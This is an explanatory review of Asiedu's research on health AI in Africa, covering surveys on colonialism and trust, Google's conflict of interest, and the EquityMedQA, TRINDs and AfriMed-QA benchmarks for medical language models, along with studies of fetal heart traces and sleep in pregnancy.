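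Of the 28 experts, 16 (57 percent) said that colonial history affects the use of health AI in former colonies, 10 said it does not, and two said maybe. Among the public, 9 percent saw a definite link between AI and colonialism, 36 percent saw a possible one, and 55 percent saw none. South Africans were the most likely to see at least a possible link, at 61 percent.

The experts who saw a connection described two main kinds. The first was dependence. In their view, colonial rule had left countries poorer and without enough control over their own technology, which made people suspicious of foreign companies that wanted their data. The second was inequality within countries. An expert on digital health said that colonial powers had favored five or six of Zambia's 72 tribes, and that new technology is still easier to introduce in those tribes' regions. Others said that former British colonies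 have an advantage in an industry that works mainly in English. A Nigerian doctor thought that habits handed down from colonial medical training still affect how doctors treat patients, and so end up in the data.

The dissenters gave several reasons. An Ethiopian researcher pointed out that Ethiopia had never been a colony. A Ghanaian machine learning specialist blamed poor leadership and corruption. A Kenyan public health expert said of colonial rule, "It's so long ago," though the same expert had warned that some people might see AI as a new attempt at colonization. A Kenyan clinical officer thought history would not be an obstacle if developers introduced AI properly. At the other extreme, one Nigerian expert called AI for social good "just a myth" unless people first dismantle the systems behind it.

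The abstract says the experts generally agreed that colonial history matters, which is too strong, since more than a third disagreed. The public's answers are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to put colonialism at the center of AI policy in Africa. The paper suggests that the experts may have answered differently from the public because interviews gave them more time to think and because they are more likely to have read about colonialism in global health. It recommends interviewing some members of the public too.

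The wording of the questions may also have mattered, since the experts were asked about health AI in former colonies and the public about AI and colonialism in general. The companion study appears to have used the same public survey, because the number of people, the month and the breakdown by country, age and sex all match. In that study, 66 percent of the public thought AI would probably strengthen rich countries at Africa's expense, so many respondents apparently expected an unequal outcome without calling it colonialism.

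The paper's recommendations do not depend on settling this dispute:

- Developers should define fairness with local people and in line with local laws and beliefs.
- The communities that a tool will affect should help to choose which problems it addresses.
- Companies should expect mistrust of foreign technology and plan for it.
- Nobody should assume that a model trained on Western data will remain fair in Africa.

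The authors add that reducing bias also requires better access to basic health care, which no adjustment to a model can provide.

### Trust in health AI

For the companion study, *Nteasee* ("to understand" in Akan, a language of Ghana), the team interviewed 50 experts in 17 countries for up to two hours each, choosing them from 445 volunteers. Five themes came up: trust, opportunities for AI, the causes of unequal health, ethical concerns, and the need for local skills and infrastructure. The experts saw uses for AI in paperwork and in helping with diagnosis where doctors are scarce, among other areas. They also described widespread mistrust, which they attributed to colonialism, misunderstanding of the technology and a lack of accountability when it fails.

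The public was more enthusiastic. Between 74 and 78 percent said they would probably trust a diagnosis or treatment that involved AI, and 98 percent expected it to benefit their country, although 47 percent were at least moderately concerned about it. An experiment also found little hostility to foreign organizations. The researchers described a project to collect health data, telling a random half of the respondents that an international organization was running it and the other half that a local one was. In the first group, 56 percent worried about privacy, compared with 46 percent in the second, but the two groups' ratings for exploitation and colonialism did not differ significantly.

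The experts may still be right, because they were often describing how other people feel, including rural patients whom the survey did not reach. The authors write that their findings challenge the assumption that the public shares experts' concerns about fairness and "data colonialism", but the findings apply only to educated people who know something about AI.

Trust is also a poor guide to quality. The survey showed people a real chatbot's answer to a user with fever, headache, night sweats and vomiting. The answer listed infections such as flu and pneumonia, food poisoning, drug side effects, autoimmune disease and cancer. It left out malaria, which causes these symptoms and is common in most of the five countries. Even so, 61 percent of respondents called the answer fully accurate, and 79 percent thought the right diagnosis was on the list. According to the paper, these ratings measure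 perceptions, not accuracy. When the user mentioned living in a village in the respondent's country, the chatbot added advice about village elders and free clinics but still did not mention malaria. The omission illustrates Asiedu's argument better than most of the survey answers do.

### Google's role

A large American company backs this research, which is awkward for work about foreign control of African technology. Google paid for the companion study, whose authors are all current or former Google employees who may own the company's stock. The 2024 paper has ten authors, eight of whom worked on fairness at an American corporation. Some conclusions suit a company that sells AI, especially the advice that policymakers should listen to the public, which is more accepting of the technology than the experts are.

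The authors disclose these connections and note that five of the ten, including Asiedu and Dieng, are of African origin. They also used a blinded survey, which presumably means respondents did not know who commissioned it. But they recruited experts for the companion study partly through their own contacts, and those experts may be friendlier to AI than others in their fields. The conflict of interest makes independent studies desirable, though the recommendations do not simply favor Google. Asiedu and colleagues call for data centers in Africa and for homegrown health datasets and tools, which would make African health systems less dependent on foreign companies.

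## Testing and building medical AI at Google

At Google, Asiedu has helped build EquityMedQA, TRINDs and AfriMed-QA, three sets of questions for testing medical language models. Each is less centered on the United States than the one before.

### Why a good exam score is not enough

Developers often test medical language models on MedQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from the United States Medical Licensing Examination. A high score is informative because much of medicine is the same everywhere. But *AfriMed-QA* (Olatunji, Nimo and colleagues, 2024) points out that countries certify their own doctors because some of medicine varies between countries. A disease can be common in one region and almost unknown in another, and children may get a vaccine earlier or later than usual because of problems with access. In her blog post *AfriMed-QA* (2025), Asiedu adds differences in drug names,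 screening advice, equipment and what patients can afford.

A model trained mostly on Western text may therefore recommend the standard American treatment to a doctor whose hospital lacks the drug and scanner it requires. Testing with local questions can reveal this mistake before any patient depends on the model. The mistake would not show up on MedQA, because the treatment would be the correct answer on an American exam.

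### EquityMedQA: questions that provoke bias

In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases* (2024), Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues studied Med-PaLM 2, a language model that Google had adapted for medicine. Asiedu was the fifth of 30 authors, most of them at Google. The team assembled seven sets of questions, 4,619 items in all, to draw out biased answers.

| Set | Size | Content |
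|---|---|---|
| Open-ended Medical Adversarial Queries | 182 questions | Biased or offensive premises, often with typos |
| Equity in Health AI | 300 questions | Well-meant questions about unequal health in the United States |
| Failure-Based Red Teaming, manual | 150 questions | Questions people wrote after studying Med-PaLM 2's biased answers |
| Failure-Based Red Teaming, automated | 3,558 questions | Variations that Med-PaLM 2 itself generated |
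| TRINDs | 106 questions | Tropical and infectious diseases |
| Counterfactual Context, manual | 123 pairs | Questions that differ only in a detail such as race, sex or place |
| Counterfactual Context, automated | 200 pairs | The same idea, with a wider range of identities |

Raters then judged the answers in three ways. They read single answers and marked any bias as minor or severe. They also compared two answers to the same question and chose the less biased one. For the paired questions, they decided whether the two ideal answers should differ, whether the model's answers did differ, and whether the pair showed bias. This step matters because a different answer is sometimes correct. For example, a patient's race should not change a kidney calculation, but the country where she lives may change the most likely diagnosis.

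Raters also chose from six kinds of bias:

- information that is wrong for some groups
- leaving out some groups' experiences
- stereotypes
- ignoring the social causes of unequal health
- accepting a prejudiced premise
- giving some people less help or worse information than others

An answer about incontinence that mentioned only women who had given birth would be an example of the second.

Eleven physicians and nine health equity experts did most of the rating. The health equity experts found bias in 12.6 percent of Med-PaLM 2's answers to the EquityMedQA questions, compared with 3 percent of its answers to ordinary consumer health questions. The physicians found bias in 14.1 percent of the EquityMedQA answers. The EquityMedQA questions evidently provoke bias, so these rates don't measure how often ordinary users would have encountered it.

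The results also depended on who was judging. On a mixture of ordinary and provocative questions, physicians reported bias in 7.8 percent of their ratings and equity experts in 22 percent. The journal version, *A toolbox for surfacing health equity harms and biases*, describes a third group, 262 members of the American public, who reported bias more often than either. Younger people reported more bias than older people.

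The raters missed some clear errors. Med-PaLM 2 repeated the false belief that Black and white patients differ in skin thickness, and only one of five physicians and one of five equity experts marked the answer as biased. Physicians typically spent about a minute on each item, which may partly explain the missed errors. Pfohl and colleagues acknowledge that their method may undercount bias.

By Asiedu's own argument, the paper has another problem. It calls for raters who know the places where people will use a model, but all the physicians and equity experts worked in the United States, Britain or India, and the nine outside advisers who helped define the kinds of bias were American. Only the TRINDs questions focused on places outside the United States, and Asiedu led the project that expanded them.

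### TRINDs: the same patient in another place

In *Contextual Evaluation of Large Language Models for Classifying Tropical and Infectious Diseases* (2024), Asiedu, Tomasev and colleagues turned 52 of the original cases into 11,719 test questions. Asiedu was the first author, and her co-authors included researchers at Google, Kenyatta University and the University of Michigan, and staff of Sierra Leone's health ministry and Nigeria's disease control agency.

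Each case combines general and more specific symptoms, the patient's age and sex, a location, and a habit or circumstance that raises the risk. The team removed these parts in various combinations to see which ones the model needed. They also changed the patient's race or gender, translated the cases into French, and had a language model write thousands of variations, half of them in the patient's own voice.

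One case describes a 28-year-old man who lives in Uige province, Angola, and keeps domestic animals. He has fever, severe headaches, aching joints, a rash and confusion, and has started falling asleep during the day. The correct diagnosis is sleeping sickness, a parasitic disease that tsetse flies spread in Africa. The altered version is the same except that he lives in San Francisco. The team made this change to all 52 cases and found that accuracy generally fell. It fell least when the description still included both kinds of symptoms and the risk factor.

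Asiedu and her co-authors conclude from this that automatically detecting a user's location might lead an app to miss a tropical disease in someone who has just come home from a trip. The concern is reasonable, but the test treats every change of diagnosis as an error, and some of the changes may have been sensible. Sleeping sickness is much less likely in a man from San Francisco, and a good doctor there would first consider other causes and ask whether he had traveled. A fairer test would accept a list of possible diagnoses or give credit for asking about travel.

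The main tests used Gemini Ultra, a general Google model, and MedLM Medium, a smaller one for medicine. Gemini identified the right disease in 61.5 percent of the original cases and MedLM in 47.9 percent. With symptoms alone, Gemini's accuracy was 46.8 percent. Adding the location and risk factor improved accuracy most, while adding age and sex did not improve it, so a user could leave them out for privacy. In French, Gemini's accuracy dropped to 46 percent.

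Changing the patient's race or gender made no significant difference, but language did. This fits Asiedu's view that the usual American categories can miss what matters in Africa. It is modest support, because inserting the word "Black" or "female" into a short case tests only one narrow kind of bias.

Asiedu and colleagues also report that accuracy on the variations rose significantly after they showed Gemini the original cases with their answers. They take this as evidence that a small set of good examples makes a model more robust. However, every variation came from one of those cases, so the model had in effect received the list of possible diagnoses. The result doesn't show that the examples would improve accuracy on a disease outside that list.

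### The comparison with human experts

Seven doctors and public health researchers answered the 52 original cases without looking anything up. Gemini did significantly better than the combined score of the top five, and it also beat their majority answer. But the five experts did better than Gemini when a case counted as solved if any one of them had the right answer. On 153 multiple-choice questions, Gemini and the experts' majority answer did equally well.

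The experts had different specialties, which probably explains why they did so well as a group. Most of them missed river blindness, which Gemini recognized, but most recognized bird flu, which gave Gemini trouble. The comparison also put the experts at a disadvantage, because in a clinic they could have consulted references and ordered tests. Several wanted pictures of the patients. Asiedu and her co-authors recommend such models as an aid to health workers, and the comparison does not support using them for more than that.

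### AfriMed-QA: exam questions from African medical schools

Researchers wrote the TRINDs cases from reference works, while people in Africa supplied most of the questions for AfriMed-QA. The partners on AfriMed-QA included the University of Cape Coast in Ghana and Intron Health, a company that had already built a website for collecting recordings of African accents. Two research communities, BioRAMP and SisonkeBiotik, and the Federation of African Medical Students Association also took part, with support from the Gates Foundation and the health organization PATH. Georgia Tech credits Tobi Olatunji and Charles Nimo with developing the dataset, and Asiedu was the paper's senior author.

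The dataset has 15,275 questions from 621 contributors at more than 60 medical schools:

- 4,039 are multiple-choice questions, nearly all from professors.
- 1,236 need a short written answer.
- 10,000 are questions that a patient or relative might ask.

Contributors had to use African sources rather than American exam guides, and a team of clinicians reviewed their work. For the consumer questions, the researchers showed people an imaginary situation, such as a roommate with stomach pain who thinks he has an ulcer, and had them write what they would ask a doctor. This avoided collecting private medical details.

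The final version of *AfriMed-QA* (Nimo, Olatunji and colleagues, 2025) reports questions from 16 countries, while an early abstract on Asiedu's Google Research page gives 15. Thirteen of the 16 are in Africa, and the others are the Philippines, the United States and Australia. Nigeria supplied about half of the questions, and Nigeria, Kenya, South Africa and Ghana together supplied 92 percent. The paper won the Best Social Impact Paper award at the 2025 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), according to the ACL's record.

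### Did the models do worse on African questions?

The team tested 30 models. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored highest, answering 79.3 percent of the professors' multiple-choice questions correctly, compared with 88.1 percent on MedQA. The models generally scored lower in surgery, pediatrics, infectious disease and obstetrics than in specialties such as kidney medicine. Those four weaker areas are especially important in poorer countries. Models small enough to run on a clinic's own equipment mostly scored between 40 and 60 percent.

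Of the 29 models with scores on both AfriMed-QA and MedQA, 21 did worse on AfriMed-QA and eight did better, and the median gap was only 1.6 percentage points. The abstract's statement that performance on the African questions "clearly lags" performance on MedQA fits the strongest models much better than the rest. The largest drop, 15.5 points, was for Gemma 2B, a very small model. It scored 17 percent on AfriMed-QA, less than guessing would get, so it probably failed to give its answers in the required form.

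Even the 8.9-point gap for GPT-4o has several possible explanations. Most of the African questions had five options, while the American ones had four. MedQA had also been public for years, so models could have been trained on its questions, whereas AfriMed-QA was new. No one had matched the two exams for difficulty, either.

The clinicians' ratings are another reason for caution, because only about a fifth of their ratings of GPT-4o's multiple-choice answers indicated that the question needed any African expertise. On those questions, they rated its answers 4.76 out of 5 for correctness on average, slightly above its overall average of 4.72. Models also did relatively well on questions that mentioned an African place, a result that Olatunji and colleagues call counterintuitive. Most of AfriMed-QA seems to test general medicine as African schools teach it. Its scores are useful, but they only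 partly show whether a model has local knowledge.

These ratings may have been generous. Mistral 7B, a small model, got about half of the professors' questions right, yet clinicians gave it an average of 4.60 for correctness on multiple-choice questions, almost as high as GPT-4o's.

Consumers preferred the models' answers to those of clinicians, partly because the clinicians had written so little. They did not rate correctness, so their preference does not mean that the models gave safer advice. When they rated how well each answer reflected African local context, every model averaged between 1.2 and 1.9 on a scale where 1 means completely absent, although the same answers scored around 4 or higher for relevance. Some questions may not have needed local detail, but these ratings are still better evidence for Asiedu's case than the gap in exam scores, because the raters directly judged whether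 the answers suited the place.

### What others have done with the questions

Other researchers quickly began using AfriMed-QA. *KGARevion* (2024), a paper on a medical question-answering system, used it as a test partly because its questions had not been online, so the underlying model could not have memorized them. The questions are now public, and Google has used them to help train MedGemma, an open medical model. A newer model could therefore score well because it was trained on the same questions, and a reliable test would need new ones.

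In later work on treatment, some of Asiedu's co-authors found that models kept defaulting to Western treatments when given no examples to follow (Nimo, Liu and colleagues, 2025, *Africa Health Check*). Their study tests cultural assumptions more directly than most exam questions do.

The AfriMed-QA team runs a public leaderboard to which anyone can submit a model, but the results in Asiedu's blog post date from May 2025. Developers have since replaced all the leading models in these studies, so the scores cover models from 2024 and early 2025 rather than those doctors can use now. The consortium, led by Stephen Moore of the University of Cape Coast, is adding other languages, images and sound.

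### From test scores to patient care

Test questions already include the important facts. One TRINDs case about a patient with Guinea worm states that the patient fetches water from a nearby stream. A real patient might not mention this unless a nurse knew to ask. The nurse would also have to decide whether to trust the model's answer, and then find the medicine.

None of the three projects put a model in a clinic or measured whether patients got better. Pfohl and colleagues write that their method cannot predict a model's effect on health, and the same is true of the other two projects' methods. The scores are a good basis for deciding whether to keep a model away from patients or to run a trial where people will use it, with local staff and the equipment they have.

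### Fetal heart traces and sleep in pregnancy

Asiedu has also worked with measurements from real patients. During labor, clinicians often use cardiotocography (CTG) to look for patterns that suggest the baby is short of oxygen. According to Google Research, an ultrasound sensor on the mother's belly tracks the baby's heart rate while a pressure sensor records contractions. Clinicians often disagree about how to read a trace, and the same clinician can read it differently on two occasions. Missing a warning sign can harm the baby, and a false alarm can lead to an unnecessary operation.

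In *Development and Evaluation of ML Models for Cardiotocography Interpretation* (2025), Chiou, Young-Lin and colleagues trained deep learning models to read the traces. Asiedu was a co-author, as was Sanmi Koyejo, who had worked with her on fairness. The team compared two measures of how each baby fared as training labels. One was the Apgar score, a clinician's quick rating of a newborn's color, pulse, breathing and responses. The other was the pH, or acidity, of blood from the umbilical cord.

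The models performed more consistently with pH than with Apgar scores. A likely reason is that acid builds up in a baby's blood when oxygen runs short, so pH is closely related to the danger the model is supposed to detect. pH is also measured by an instrument, while an Apgar score depends partly on who gives it and can be low for other reasons, so a model trained on Apgar scores learns from less reliable labels. Asiedu's early cervical program had a similar weakness, since some of its "healthy" labels rested on one examiner's opinion.

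The team also compared performance across demographic and clinical groups, and suggested that the models could help hospitals with limited resources. The models would first have to be shown to work in those hospitals, for the reasons Asiedu gives in her work on fairness.

Another 2025 paper she co-authored used Fitbit data from 2,540 people in the United States and Canada to follow sleep before, during and after pregnancy. Average sleep rose from 425 minutes a night to 448 in the tenth week of pregnancy and then declined. A year and a half after birth, participants still spent about 15 minutes less in bed than before pregnancy.
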